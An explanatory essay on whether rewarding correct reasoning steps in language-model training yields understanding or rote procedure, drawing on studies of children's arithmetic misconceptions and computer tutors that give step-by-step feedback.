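# Whether rewarding correct reasoning steps teaches language models understanding or rote procedure

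## What step rewards are and what would count as understanding

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text, and developers now commonly train them to write out their reasoning before they answer a question. In part of this training, the model attempts a problem and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can depend on the final answer alone (answer reward, which researchers call outcome supervision) or on each step of the written reasoning (step reward, or process supervision).

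The case for step rewards resembles the case for making pupils show their working, and it is open to the same doubt, since a pupil can reproduce the working for one kind of problem without understanding why it works. Psychologists have spent decades on tests that distinguish understanding a procedure from reproducing it, and those tests also suit models. Few experiments have applied them to models rewarded for steps, so much of the evidence is indirect.

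A small problem illustrates most of the ideas. A shop cuts the price of an $80 jacket by 25% and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. The jacket costs $60 after the cut and $66 after the tax. A tempting mistake is to combine the two percentages into a single 15% discount, which gives $68.

### How a reward changes what a model writes

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the problem and everything it has written so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. The reasoning it writes before its answer is called the trace. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so writing "80 × 0.75 = 60" makes "60 × 1.10 = 66" more likely to follow. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

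Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simplest form of the training rule. The model writes a trace and receives a reward R. The procedure subtracts a baseline b, roughly the expected reward on that problem. It then raises the log-probability of every token in the trace in proportion to R − b, or lowers it if the difference is negative. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several traces for the same problem, uses their mean reward as the baseline, and divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

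Suppose a model writes four traces for the jacket problem. Three end in $66 and receive a reward of 1, and one ends in $68 and receives 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each trace with the right answer gets a push of about +0.58 and the other gets about −1.73. If one of the three successful traces contains the error "10% of 80 is 6", that line gets the same +0.58 as the sound steps in the other two.

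### The two rewards as formulas

For a trace with n steps, whose scores are r₁ to rₙ:

- answer reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise
- step reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, or the same sum divided by n

If step scores are never negative, summing them lets a model raise its reward by padding its solution with extra steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) instead averages them, so the reward is the share of steps that are correct, but it still penalizes traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference solution. It also tests mixtures of the two rewards, λ × step reward + (1 − λ) × answer reward, with λ between 0 and 1.

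Under their definition of "correct", a step scores 1 if its result matches a calculation in the reference solution, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model multiplies 0.75 by 1.10 to get 0.825, and then 80 by 0.825 to get 66. Both steps are sound, and arguably show a better grasp of percentages than the usual route does. But if the reference solution calculates $60 first, only the model's second step matches. This type of step reward therefore partly rewards following one particular route, which is close to what people mean by rote.

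When the reward is a single number, the share of correct steps in the whole trace, GRPO still raises or lowers the probability of all the tokens together, whether their steps were correct or not. Other systems reward each step separately. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early one, Math-Shepherd, which used the score of every intermediate step as a reward. Such scores usually come from a step grader, which papers call a process reward model (PRM). This is a second model that reads the problem and the solution so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. An answer grader, or outcome reward model, gives one score to a whole solution.

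The boundary between these graders isn't sharp. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader that checks the steps of a complete proof for gaps and errors, then gives the whole proof a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They did this because a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. Even so, prominent published recipes for training reasoning models mainly reward the answer, as Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*.

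### Two things a step score can mean

A score of 0.9 for a step could mean that the step is very probably correct, or that a model continuing from it would very probably reach the right answer. Papers use the name "process reward model" in both senses, a confusion that Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) stress that judging whether the current step is correct is different from predicting whether the rest of the solution will reach the right answer.

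Checking correctness takes a lot of work because a person or a capable model has to read every step. It also becomes unclear which steps are correct after a mistake. For example, once a trace contains "10% of 80 is 6", the next line, "60 + 6 = 66", could be counted as right or wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues avoid the question by labelling only the position of the first error.

The forecast requires far fewer resources. A model is given the solution up to the step in question and finishes it N times. If K of those completions end in the right answer, the step's score is K/N. In an example from *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), three successes in five completions give a score of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions per step and compared two kinds of label. The "soft" label is the proportion itself, and the "hard" label is 1 if any completion succeeds. The hard label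 worked best, and the grader got worse as they required more successes before calling a step correct.

The jacket problem shows how the two meanings can differ on the same step. Suppose a trace begins with the wrong step "the discount and the tax together take 15% off". An able model might continue with "wait, the tax applies to the reduced price", start again and reach $66 in seven completions out of eight. The wrong step then gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1. Or suppose the trace begins with the correct step "the reduced price is $60", but the model completing it always calculates tax on the full price. All eight completions end in $68, so the correct step scores 0.

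Both cases occur in practice. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human judgments of the same steps. The two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model completed the solutions. Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63% agreement, slightly below a 1.5-billion-parameter model built for mathematics, partly because strong models correct mistakes in the steps they are given. As *SCAN* (2025) points out, a grader trained on such labels estimates the potential of the model that completed the solutions.

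The two kinds of score also need to be combined differently. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores gives a reasonable score for the whole solution. Forecasts overlap because each one already concerns the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that for graders trained on forecasts, the last score alone worked better than the product.

A step reward based on forecasts of whether the model will reach the right answer is still an answer reward, spread over the steps. Such forecasts can be useful, and a mistake that any competent model would repair does little harm when only the answer matters. But results from this kind of reward don't show what rewarding correct reasoning does.

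### Two kinds of knowledge, and the trouble with measuring them

Procedural knowledge is the ability to carry out a sequence of actions that solves a kind of problem. Conceptual knowledge is an implicit or explicit grasp of a domain's principles and how they relate. Schneider and Stern (2010), in *The Developmental Relations Between Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge*, add that practice can make a procedure automatic, which makes it fast but hard to put into words or adapt, so it often stays tied to one type of problem.

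Researchers agree less on conceptual knowledge. In *Defining and measuring conceptual knowledge in mathematics*, Crooks and Alibali (2014) collected 85 general sources that define it and found six types of definition, with some sources using several. The most common types were knowledge of connections within a domain (65% of sources) and knowledge of general principles (56%), while 28% of sources included knowing why a procedure works. Only 14 sources discussed whether a person must be able to put this knowledge into words, and 12 of those did not require this.

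Transfer is success on problems other than the practised ones. In near transfer the new problems differ slightly, and in far transfer they differ in structure. A misconception is a stable wrong belief or rule that produces predictable errors and sometimes correct answers. Correct answers can also come from a rule with no concept behind it. Crooks and Alibali describe children who count a row of objects and, when asked how many there are, repeat the last number they said. These children answer correctly but may not know that the number describes the whole row.

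Researchers test whether people understand a concept by asking them to explain a principle or define a symbol such as the equals sign. They also show people a procedure being carried out and ask whether it is correct. In counting studies, the experimenter may start from the middle of the row, which is unusual but valid, and young children find such counts harder to judge than ordinary correct ones. Researchers also set new problems that people can solve by applying a principle instead of calculating. For example, someone who understands equality and knows that 17 fills the blank in __ + 18 = 35 can tell without adding that it also fills the blank in __ + 18 + 27 = 35 + 27.

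Schneider and Stern tested the natural assumption that all these tasks measure one thing and that speed and accuracy on routine problems measure another. They studied fifth and sixth graders learning decimal fractions. Four common measures of conceptual knowledge had the children judge strategies, match decimals to pie charts, say which of two decimals is larger, and explain general properties. Four measures of procedural knowledge, all based on placing decimals on a number line, were accuracy, speed, how much better the children did in the practised direction than in the reverse, and how much doing a second task at the same time hurt their performance.

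In Schneider and Stern's first study, with 84 children, one group received an explanation of decimals, one practised the number line, and a control group worked on a text about elephants. The explanation should have raised all four conceptual measures, and the practice all four procedural ones. Only two of the eight measures, explanation and accuracy, showed the predicted effect. The second study tested 205 children three times. Measures meant to capture the same kind of knowledge shared only 14% to 49% of their variance. Yet in a statistical model with one underlying factor for each kind, the two factors correlated at 0.93 to 0.97, and a model with a single factor fitted about as well. Schneider and Stern leave open whether there is only one kind of knowledge, warning that such weakly related measures can inflate the correlation between the factors.

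In their view, every test score measures several things at once. An explanation reflects grasp of the principle, but also vocabulary, reasoning skill, random error, and probably some procedural knowledge. With language models the mixture changes for the worse. Asking for an explanation may underrate a child who lacks the words, whereas a model trained on a great many explanations may produce a good one for a principle it can't apply.

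The sensible way to check for understanding is to use several different tests. Schneider and Stern quote a 1984 argument by Greeno, Riley and Gelman that any single sign of understanding has another explanation, such as rote learning or trial and error, but a combination of different signs can make a compelling case.

### What the jacket can test

For a price P, a discount d and a tax rate t, the correct total is P(1 − d)(1 + t). Adding the percentages gives P(1 − d + t), which is too high by P × d × t. For the jacket, the error is $80 × 0.25 × 0.10, or $2.

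A near-transfer item changes the numbers. Boots at $50, cut by 20% and then taxed at 5%, cost $42, but a learner who adds the percentages gets $42.50. A far-transfer item reverses the problem. A coat costs $99 after a 25% cut and 10% tax, and the learner has to find the original price. The memorised sequence doesn't work here unless it is changed. The learner has to see that $99 is 1.10 times the reduced price, so the reduced price is $90, and that $90 is three quarters of the original price, so the original price is $120. Someone who tries to undo the changes by taking off 10% and adding 25% gets $111.38.

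One concept question is whether the jacket would cost less if the shop added the tax first and then took 25% off the total. It wouldn't, because each change multiplies the price, so the order doesn't matter. The tax brings the price to $88, and the discount brings that to $66. But a "no" alone is weak evidence of understanding, since a learner who adds the percentages would also say no, because −25 + 10 equals 10 − 25. A grader needs the learner's reason to distinguish the two.

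The misconception does no harm on some problems. If the shop charges tax on the full $80 price, the customer pays $60 plus $8, so $68 is now correct. The working "25% off and 10% on makes 15% off" is now valid too, because both percentages refer to the same $80. Neither an answer reward nor a step reward could detect the misconception here, and a training set full of such problems would reinforce it under both. Comparing the model's work on these problems with its work on one where the two percentages have different bases would expose it.

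### Answers and traces can disagree

A trace is valid if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and the steps derive the answer given. A trace can be valid or invalid and its answer can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations, shown here for the original jacket.

| | Valid trace | Invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 80 × 0.75 = 60; 60 × 1.10 = 66 | 80 − 20 = 60; 10% of 80 is 6; 60 + 6 = 66 |
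| **Wrong answer** | 80 × 0.75 = 60; 60 × 1.10 = 66, but the answer key taxes the full price and has 68 | 25% off and 10% on makes 15% off; 85% of 80 is 68 |

Right answers with invalid traces are the main argument for step rewards, and they are not rare. Zhang and colleagues took solutions in which a mathematics model had reached the correct answer and had people check them line by line. A substantial share contained errors in the working, and the share was larger for harder problems. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that of 80 correct answers to counts beyond the models' measured capacity, 30 came with a trace in which no counting took place.

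The opposite case, a valid trace with a wrong answer, should almost never occur on a well-posed problem. It requires either a wrong answer key, as in the table, or a looser definition of validity. Puduppully and colleagues use a program to check small models' traces, and call a trace valid if it defines every quantity before using it, computes each one from the inputs the problem prescribes, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity asked for. These checks don't cover the choice of operation, so a jacket trace that subtracted the $6 tax and ended at $54 would pass. *TRACE* (2026), which scores how well a model structures its argument, lists well-structured traces that fail because of a false premise or a misread question, but these are invalid under the stricter definition.

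A valid trace is still weak evidence of understanding when the model has practised the problem, because a memorised procedure also produces valid traces. "Understanding" here means success across the whole range of tests: near and far transfer, questions about concepts, and items that expose misconceptions. It refers to what the model can do, not to whether it is conscious.

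## Schoolchildren who get the steps right without the concept

### Benny and the answer key

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a well-known case of good marks concealing wrong beliefs. Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI) was an American programme in which pupils worked alone through a sequence of skills and took a test on each. Benny was twelve and had used it since second grade. He had completed more units than most of his class, and his teacher regarded him as one of her best mathematics pupils. Erlwanger, who was visiting the class to help struggling pupils, learned from talking to Benny that he thought 2/10 was 1.2.

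Benny converted fractions to decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and then putting in a decimal point, so 5/10 became 1.5 and 400/400 became 8.00. He applied this rule consistently and could explain it. He also knew that it gave 4/11 and 11/4 the same value, 1.5, and saw nothing wrong with that.

Benny also had a rule for placing the decimal point. He treated the digits as whole numbers, counted the decimal places in the problem and left the same number of places in the answer. Schools teach this rule for multiplication, and it correctly gave him 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. But Benny used it for addition too, so 0.3 + 0.4 came to 0.07. A teacher who checked every step of his multiplication would have found no mistakes. Benny didn't know why the rule works for multiplication (a tenth of a tenth is a hundredth), so he had no reason to stop using it when he added.

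The marking missed this for several reasons. A classroom aide compared Benny's answers with a key and handed the work back to him, so his teacher saw a problem only if he raised it. The pass mark was 80%, so he could pass using a wrong rule if it spoiled no more than a fifth of his answers. When he fell short, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. Patterns were easy to find because many exercise sets opened with a model answer and then repeated the same form. In one set, pupils wrote mixed fractions such as 6 24/100 as decimals, which a child can do by copying the digits.

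Benny had also stopped trusting the key, partly with good reason. If he wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2, the aide marked it wrong, although he knew the two were equal. He concluded that many different-looking answers were the same. He thought 2 + 0.3 made 0.5 "in decimals" and 2 3/10 in fractions, and that both were right. The step reward that Palandye and colleagues used can deny credit to sound working, just as the aide did when she marked 2/4 wrong.

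Erlwanger then gave Benny remedial lessons twice a week for eight weeks, and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny now converted 29/10 and 8/100 correctly. But he still said that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07 while 3/10 + 4/10 was 0.7, and defended the difference by saying that the second problem had no decimals in it. Measuring things unsettled him more. His height and a friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, obviously came to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30.

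This case involves only one child, and his programme rewarded answers. Erlwanger blames that for letting the wrong rules develop. The case therefore supports looking at pupils' working, although the multiplication example suggests that this would not always have been enough.

### Bugs in subtraction

Psychologists later found wrong rules of this kind in many children. In *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), an error counts as systematic if some procedure reproduces the child's wrong answers, and a "bug" is a precisely defined faulty variation on the correct procedure. A bug must predict both which problems the child will get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer. Researchers used computer programs to search for bugs in the work of thousands of pupils. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that they found 76 in subtraction alone.

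A pupil with the bug called Smaller-From-Larger takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Here is that pupil's work on two problems:

| Problem | Units column | Tens column | Pupil's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 38 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 26 | 14 |
| 58 − 32 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 26 | 26 |

The working is identical, and on the second problem all of it is correct. If a worksheet contains only problems like the second, the pupil gets full marks whether the teacher marks just the answers or checks every column. If four problems in twenty need borrowing, the pupil scores 80% and passes by IPI's standard. A single borrowing problem exposes the bug under either kind of marking, so the choice of problems matters much more here than whether the teacher checks the columns.

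Practising a skill isn't always enough to learn it correctly, as another bug, Always-Borrow-Left, shows. To solve 65 − 19, a pupil crosses out the 6, writes 5 above it, and gets 46. The 6 is in the next column to the left, which is also the leftmost column, so a pupil who has learned "borrow from the leftmost column" writes exactly the same working as one who has learned the correct rule. They differ on 365 − 109, where the first pupil borrows from the hundreds column and gets 166 instead of 256.

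VanLehn reports this bug in only 6 of 375 pupils who had bugs. It probably arises because all the textbooks that pupils in the sample used introduced borrowing with two-column problems only. On those problems, a step grader that checked every crossed-out digit would give both rules a perfect score, however good its mathematics, because both produce correct steps.

Brown and VanLehn explain many bugs as improvisations. A pupil who lacks one rule of the procedure finds some way to carry on. For example, a pupil who doesn't know when to borrow gets stuck at 2 − 8 in the units column of 52 − 38. Some pupils swap the digits and get 26, some write zero and get 20, and others leave the column blank or abandon the problem. Brown and VanLehn had seen all four bugs in children's work. None of these repairs requires the pupil to think about what the digits stand for.

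VanLehn (1983) writes in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* that most elementary school pupils only dimly grasp how subtraction depends on base-ten numbers. In *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, VanLehn (1985) argues that children learn such procedures mainly by generalising from worked examples, and that the teacher's explanations help mostly by indicating what to generalise. He assumes that pupils who learn this way know the steps without knowing the purpose of each one. That would explain how pupils arrive at Always-Borrow-Left, a rule that fits the examples although no teacher would state it.

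Wrong rules are common enough to matter, but the theory doesn't cover every child. Some pupils switch from one bug to another in the middle of a test. In one study that VanLehn cites, 49% of third graders had a stable subtraction bug, against 27% of fourth graders and 13% of fifth graders, because more of the older children had learned the correct method. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that diagnostic programs failed on about half of the children they analysed. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* describes a simpler model, which mostly drops single rules from the correct procedure or adds rules from other arithmetical tasks. It accounts for about two thirds of ten-year-olds' errors, excluding misremembered number facts.

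### Teaching the concept or teaching the procedure

The subtraction studies describe what pupils learned, but can't show what they would have learned from a different lesson. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999), in *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, tested the effect of different lessons directly, using problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The answer is 9, but most children of about ten add all the numbers and write 15, or add only those before the equals sign and write 12. Many of them read the sign as an instruction to find a total.

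Rittle-Johnson and Alibali took 59 fourth and fifth graders who had failed two such problems and randomly assigned them to three groups. Eleven children in the two teaching groups solved a problem correctly just before the lesson, so they received no teaching. That left 17 children who were taught the concept, 15 who were taught a procedure and 16 who had no lesson.

The concept lesson taught that the numbers after the equals sign must add up to the same amount as the numbers before it, but gave no method. The procedure lesson gave the shortcut of adding the 4 and the 5 because there is a 3 on both sides. Children heard their lesson twice, tried a new problem each time, and then solved four more of the same form. The next day, all three groups answered questions about the concept and attempted ten altered problems.

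The two lessons worked about equally well on problems of the practised form. A correct method was used by 93% of the procedure group and 82% of the concept group, so a teacher who looked only at this work would have had little reason to prefer either lesson.

Both groups also improved on seven questions about equality, such as what the equals sign means. The concept group gained 1.18 points on average and the procedure group 0.67, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small. In the procedure group, 53% of the children improved, but so did 38% of the children who had no lesson, so the procedure lesson may have helped fewer than 53%.

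A second measure asked the children to rate correct and incorrect methods that other pupils had supposedly used. Each rating ran from 0 to 2, and the score was the average rating of the correct methods minus that of the incorrect ones. It rose by 0.52 in the concept group and by 0.23 in the procedure group. But when Rittle-Johnson and Alibali left out the shortcut, the concept group's score rose by 0.54 and the procedure group's fell by 0.26. The children in the procedure group had learned that their own method was a good one, and on average they rated the other correct methods lower than before. A test that asks a language model to judge solutions should therefore include correct methods that the model's training didn't use.

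The groups differed much more clearly on the altered problems. Out of ten, the concept group solved 5.9 on average, the procedure group 1.7 and the children without a lesson 2.7. These averages don't show that the procedure lesson did harm, because four children in the no-lesson group solved all ten problems, while the other twelve averaged 0.25. Those four could probably already solve such problems, but the group took no pretest that would have identified them.

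The two taught groups did not differ when addition was changed to multiplication. The procedure group did worse when the blank came straight after the equals sign, as in 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, or when no number appeared on both sides. The shortcut can't solve problems of the second type, but it still works when only the blank has moved. The procedure group rarely misapplied the shortcut (on fewer than 5% of attempts). Usually they went back to their old wrong method or picked up another common wrong method.

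The experiment was small, the lesson was short, and the test came a day later. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali also point out that their concept lesson was closely tied to the problems, and that several procedures, or one whose reason is easier to see, might have transferred better. But adding an explanation may not be enough. They cite a 1991 experiment by Perry in which children who learned both the concept and a procedure transferred no better than children who learned only the procedure.

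### Whether procedures lead to concepts over time

A single lesson may be too short for practice to turn into understanding. By 2015, evidence from across mathematics learning suggested that procedural and conceptual knowledge support each other. Few researchers had compared different orders of teaching, so the popular advice to start with concepts had little direct evidence behind it.

A larger and later study found influence in only one direction. Xu, Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Investigation of the Co-Development and Bidirectional Relations Among Whole Number*, tested 1,055 Chinese pupils four times, six months apart, during fourth and fifth grade. For the procedural items, pupils added and subtracted fractions. The conceptual items included ordering fractions and explaining why it is wrong to say that 4/7 can't go on a number line because 4 and 7 are both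 greater than 1.

Their statistical model predicted each score from the pupil's scores six months earlier, allowing for whole-number arithmetic and non-verbal reasoning. Other things being equal, a pupil who was one standard deviation higher in conceptual knowledge at the second-to-last test was about 0.21 standard deviations higher in procedural knowledge at the last one. The corresponding figure for procedural knowledge predicting later conceptual knowledge was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Over the previous six months, the two figures were 0.09 and 0.05. Only the first was significant, but the two are too close to conclude much about which direction matters more, so the good evidence for a one-way influence comes from the final interval.

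Earlier studies that followed American pupils found that each kind of knowledge predicted growth in the other. Xu and colleagues suspect that teaching explains the difference. Chinese schools introduce fractions as units that pupils can count and combine, and postpone formal work on unlike denominators until fifth grade. Pupils therefore usually learn the ideas behind a procedure before the procedure itself, so they may have less to learn about those ideas from practice. This explanation is speculative, since the study didn't compare ways of teaching, and a model of this kind can't rule out every other cause. The findings still make it hard to believe that practising correct steps automatically produces understanding. Whether it does seems to depend on what else the learner knows and what the lessons draw attention to.

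### From children to language models

None of these children received a reward for each correct step. Benny's programme marked his answers, the subtraction pupils learned largely from worked examples, and the children in the equals-sign experiment were told a method. Applying the results to step rewards is therefore an extrapolation, but it leads to some fairly definite predictions.

A model rewarded for correct steps should become good at the kind of problem it practises, but it should gain less on problems changed in ways that require adapting the procedure. If the training problems never distinguish a right rule from a wrong one, step rewards will not favour the right rule, as with the jacket taxed on its full price. Step rewards should still be better than answer rewards at catching mistakes that happen to leave the answer right. More varied problems should help under both kinds of reward.

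The comparison is weak in at least three places. One is the amount of practice. VanLehn describes American pupils as having about ten lessons on new subtraction material over three years, and the children who learned about the equals sign tried two problems during their lesson. Reward training can involve many attempts at each of thousands of problems. That much practice could eliminate rules like Always-Borrow-Left if the problems are varied enough, but if they aren't, it could strengthen a narrow procedure far more than a worksheet could.

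Children and language models differ even more in their prior knowledge. Only 19% of the children who failed the first equals-sign test could define the sign properly. VanLehn chose to study arithmetic partly because its procedures mean almost nothing to most pupils, so their other knowledge would not complicate the study. A language model has trained on a vast number of explanations of equality, borrowing and fractions before it receives any reward. Rewarding its steps might make it use a concept it had already learned from text, whereas most of these children had no such concept.

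Pupils also learn differently from language models. In a theory that VanLehn proposed in 1987 and called largely speculative, a pupil who gets stuck asks for help, sees a few actions and turns them into a new piece of procedure. One demonstration may be enough. Reward training works only on solutions the model has produced itself, so it can't strengthen a needed step that the model never writes.

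Benny could also keep his rule despite a mark he disagreed with. A model in training can't disregard an unfair score this way, so his stubbornness is a poor guide to how models respond to correction. The subtraction example carries over much better because it doesn't depend on how the learner's mind works. The correct rule and Smaller-From-Larger earn the same reward on 58 − 32.

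## Computer tutors that correct students at every step

Students who use a cognitive tutor, unlike the children described so far, are told whether each step is correct as soon as they take it. The program checks the step against a model of correct performance. This immediate feedback is the closest human counterpart to step rewards. Researchers have been testing these tutors since the 1980s, sometimes against software that checks only the final answer.

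### How a cognitive tutor follows a student

*Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reviews ten years of building such programs at Carnegie Mellon University, mainly for geometry, algebra and the programming language Lisp. Each tutor contains a set of rules that can solve the exercises in the ways students are supposed to. A rule ties a goal to an action. In geometry, for example, if the goal is to prove that two triangles are congruent, the student should try to prove that their corresponding parts are congruent.

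After each action by the student, the program checks whether one of its rules could have produced the same action at that point. If so, the student carries on. The program also contains faulty rules, much like the subtraction bugs, and if one of these matches the student's action, a message explains the mistake. The original Lisp tutor checked almost every symbol and made students correct each error before continuing. If a student made the same type of error three times, or two errors that the program didn't recognise, the tutor showed them the next step.

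In one exercise, the student writes a function that takes a number such as 8 and returns the list of whole numbers from 1 to 8. The instructions recommend counting down, so that each new number can go at the front of the list. A student who starts the counter at 1 immediately gets a message that the starting value can't be a constant, because it will differ each time someone uses the function. If the student later uses the wrong command to join 7 to the list (8), they get a message that this gives (7 (8)), a list inside a list, instead of (7 8).

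A tutor of this kind can reject a sound step that its rules don't cover, just as a step reward based on a reference solution can. This was rarely a problem when teaching Lisp. Some later versions of the tutor ran any program they didn't recognise on test cases and accepted it if it worked, and only about 5% of these programs did.

The comparison with step rewards is also loose because a student can read an explanation and think about it, whereas a reward is only a number. Anderson and colleagues tested what the explanations contribute by giving some students using the Lisp tutor the usual messages and telling others only that they had made an error. The messages helped during practice. Students who received them made errors on 15% of rule uses, compared with 22% for the others, and corrected 65% of their errors at the first attempt, compared with 38%. But the two groups' test scores did not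 differ statistically significantly. Students with explanations scored 90% on a quiz straight afterwards and 76% on the final exam, while those without scored 91% and 80%.

The geometry tutor's original messages also had no lasting benefit, but Jean McKendree rewrote them to address the specific problems, and students who saw the new messages did better in the end. Some students who did not see them had worked through all the exercises while still misunderstanding the geometry. For the Lisp students, who had plenty of practice, it was enough to be told whether each step was right, which is all a step reward provides. It was not enough for everyone in the shorter geometry course.

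### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

*Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (VanLehn, 2011) is a review that combines many evaluations of human and computer tutoring. It reports each effect as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.76 moves an average student from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 78th, and an effect of 0.31 to about the 62nd.

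| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect | Statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on answers against no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Feedback on steps against no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Feedback finer than a step against no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human tutor against no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Feedback on steps against feedback on answers | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
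| Feedback finer than a step against feedback on steps | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human tutor against feedback on steps | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |

The figures 0.76 and 0.31 come from different studies, with different students, subjects and tests, so the gap between them is weaker evidence for feedback on steps than it looks. Only two of the effects come from direct comparisons of the two kinds of feedback. They average 0.40, and only one is reliable. Feedback on steps probably works better, but these results don't show that it works more than twice as well.

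VanLehn attributes the advantage to students making fewer inferences between one piece of feedback and the next. A student who learns only that $68 is the wrong price for the jacket has to search the whole solution for the mistake. If the feedback comes as soon as the student writes "15% off", the student has only one idea to reconsider. By this reasoning, finer feedback should help even more. This was long the standard explanation for why human tutors, who can discuss a step at any level of detail, were thought to be better.

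The evidence doesn't support that extension. The physics tutor Andes displayed a short text when a student made a conceptual error, and a modified version instead asked a series of questions covering the same content. In three small studies, students who were asked the questions never did reliably better than those who read the text. Seven other physics experiments generally found no difference between human tutors, programs that held a dialogue about a faulty step and a program that showed a text about it. However, students who had never taken physics learned more from human tutors when the material was written for students who had. Most students can apparently repair a single step on their own once they know it is wrong, so more detailed help matters mainly when the step is too big for them.

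The average of 0.40 for finer feedback also comes from a separate set of studies, so it may not mean that finer feedback does harm. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) combined 50 evaluations that compared computer tutors with ordinary teaching, and found almost equal effects of 0.60 for feedback on steps and 0.63 for finer feedback.

Human tutors behave much like the programs. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* describes tutors who mostly give hints, indicate whether a step is right and explain corrections. They usually know which correct ideas a student lacks, but they rarely look for misconceptions, so many of them might well have missed Benny's rules too. When researchers told tutors about their students' specific misconceptions, the tutors typically taught no differently and no better.

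### Four versions of the Lisp tutor

An experiment by Albert Corbett and John Anderson compared kinds of feedback more directly, because all the students did the same exercises. One version of the Lisp tutor interrupted at every error and required a correction. Another displayed errors in bold but let the student carry on. A third checked the program only when the student asked. The fourth let students find out only whether their whole solution was correct, so it resembles an answer reward.

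After five lessons, students took one test on paper and one at a computer. Anderson and colleagues report average scores of 55%, 55% and 58% for the three groups with step-by-step help and 43% for the group without it. The differences among the three groups with help were not reliable. The groups differed much more in how fast they learned. Students whose errors the tutor corrected at once finished the exercises fastest, in about a third of the time that students without step-by-step help needed.

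The students without help, who scored 43%, failed to solve a quarter of the exercises, while the three helped groups had to reach a working solution to every one. Anderson and colleagues think that test scores depend mainly on which exercises a student has solved and understood. If so, feedback on steps raised scores by helping students finish exercises they would otherwise have failed to solve, and students learned about as much from the solutions they reached whichever kind of feedback they got.

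An earlier experiment fits this interpretation. Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, gave 55 students one of four similar versions for the first two lessons of a course. Most students could eventually solve these 20 exercises without help. This time the four groups, including the one without a tutor, did not differ reliably in their scores or the time they took. Feedback on steps seems to matter most when the problems are hard enough for learners to get stuck.

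The students rarely took advantage of their freedom. In the five-lesson experiment, those who could ask for feedback at any time finished a complete draft before asking in 90% of exercises. Those who saw their errors in bold fixed 80% of them immediately, although they could have left them for later. Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, conclude that students need explicit guidance to benefit from more control.

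### Letting students make errors and fix them

If a tutor corrects every error immediately, the student gets little practice at noticing errors and may miss them later when working without the tutor. Some researchers have therefore recommended delaying feedback. In a 2003 doctoral thesis, Santosh Mathan argued that the timing matters less than the kind of performance a tutor is designed to teach. Most tutors train students to perform like an expert who gets each step right the first time. Mathan proposed training them to perform like an "intelligent novice", who makes some reasonable errors but can detect and correct them.

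Mathan tested this on people learning to use spreadsheets, where a mistake may have no visible effect at first. Suppose column A lists prices from cell A2 downwards, and cell D1 contains the tax rate. The formula =A2*D1 calculates the tax on the first item. But when the user copies it to the next row, the spreadsheet changes both references, giving =A3*D2. Cell D2 is empty, so the tax on the second item comes out as zero. The correct formula is =A2*$D$1, because the dollar signs keep the reference to D1 fixed.

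A tutor that expects expert performance would flag an error as soon as the learner entered =A2*D1. A tutor built for the intelligent novice would let the learner copy the formula and see the zeros, then guide the learner through finding and fixing the cause. The learner has a chance to see why the dollar signs are necessary, not just that the tutor requires them.

Learners in the intelligent novice group, who could make errors and received guidance in finding and fixing them, understood the principles better than learners whose errors the tutor corrected at once. They also remembered more over time and did better on transfer problems.

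The guidance probably matters as much as the freedom to make errors. An error teaches little if the learner doesn't notice it or can't work out what caused it, and novices often struggle with both. The passive students' results in Corbett and Anderson's experiment are consistent with this, since the freedom to find their own errors did not by itself improve their scores.

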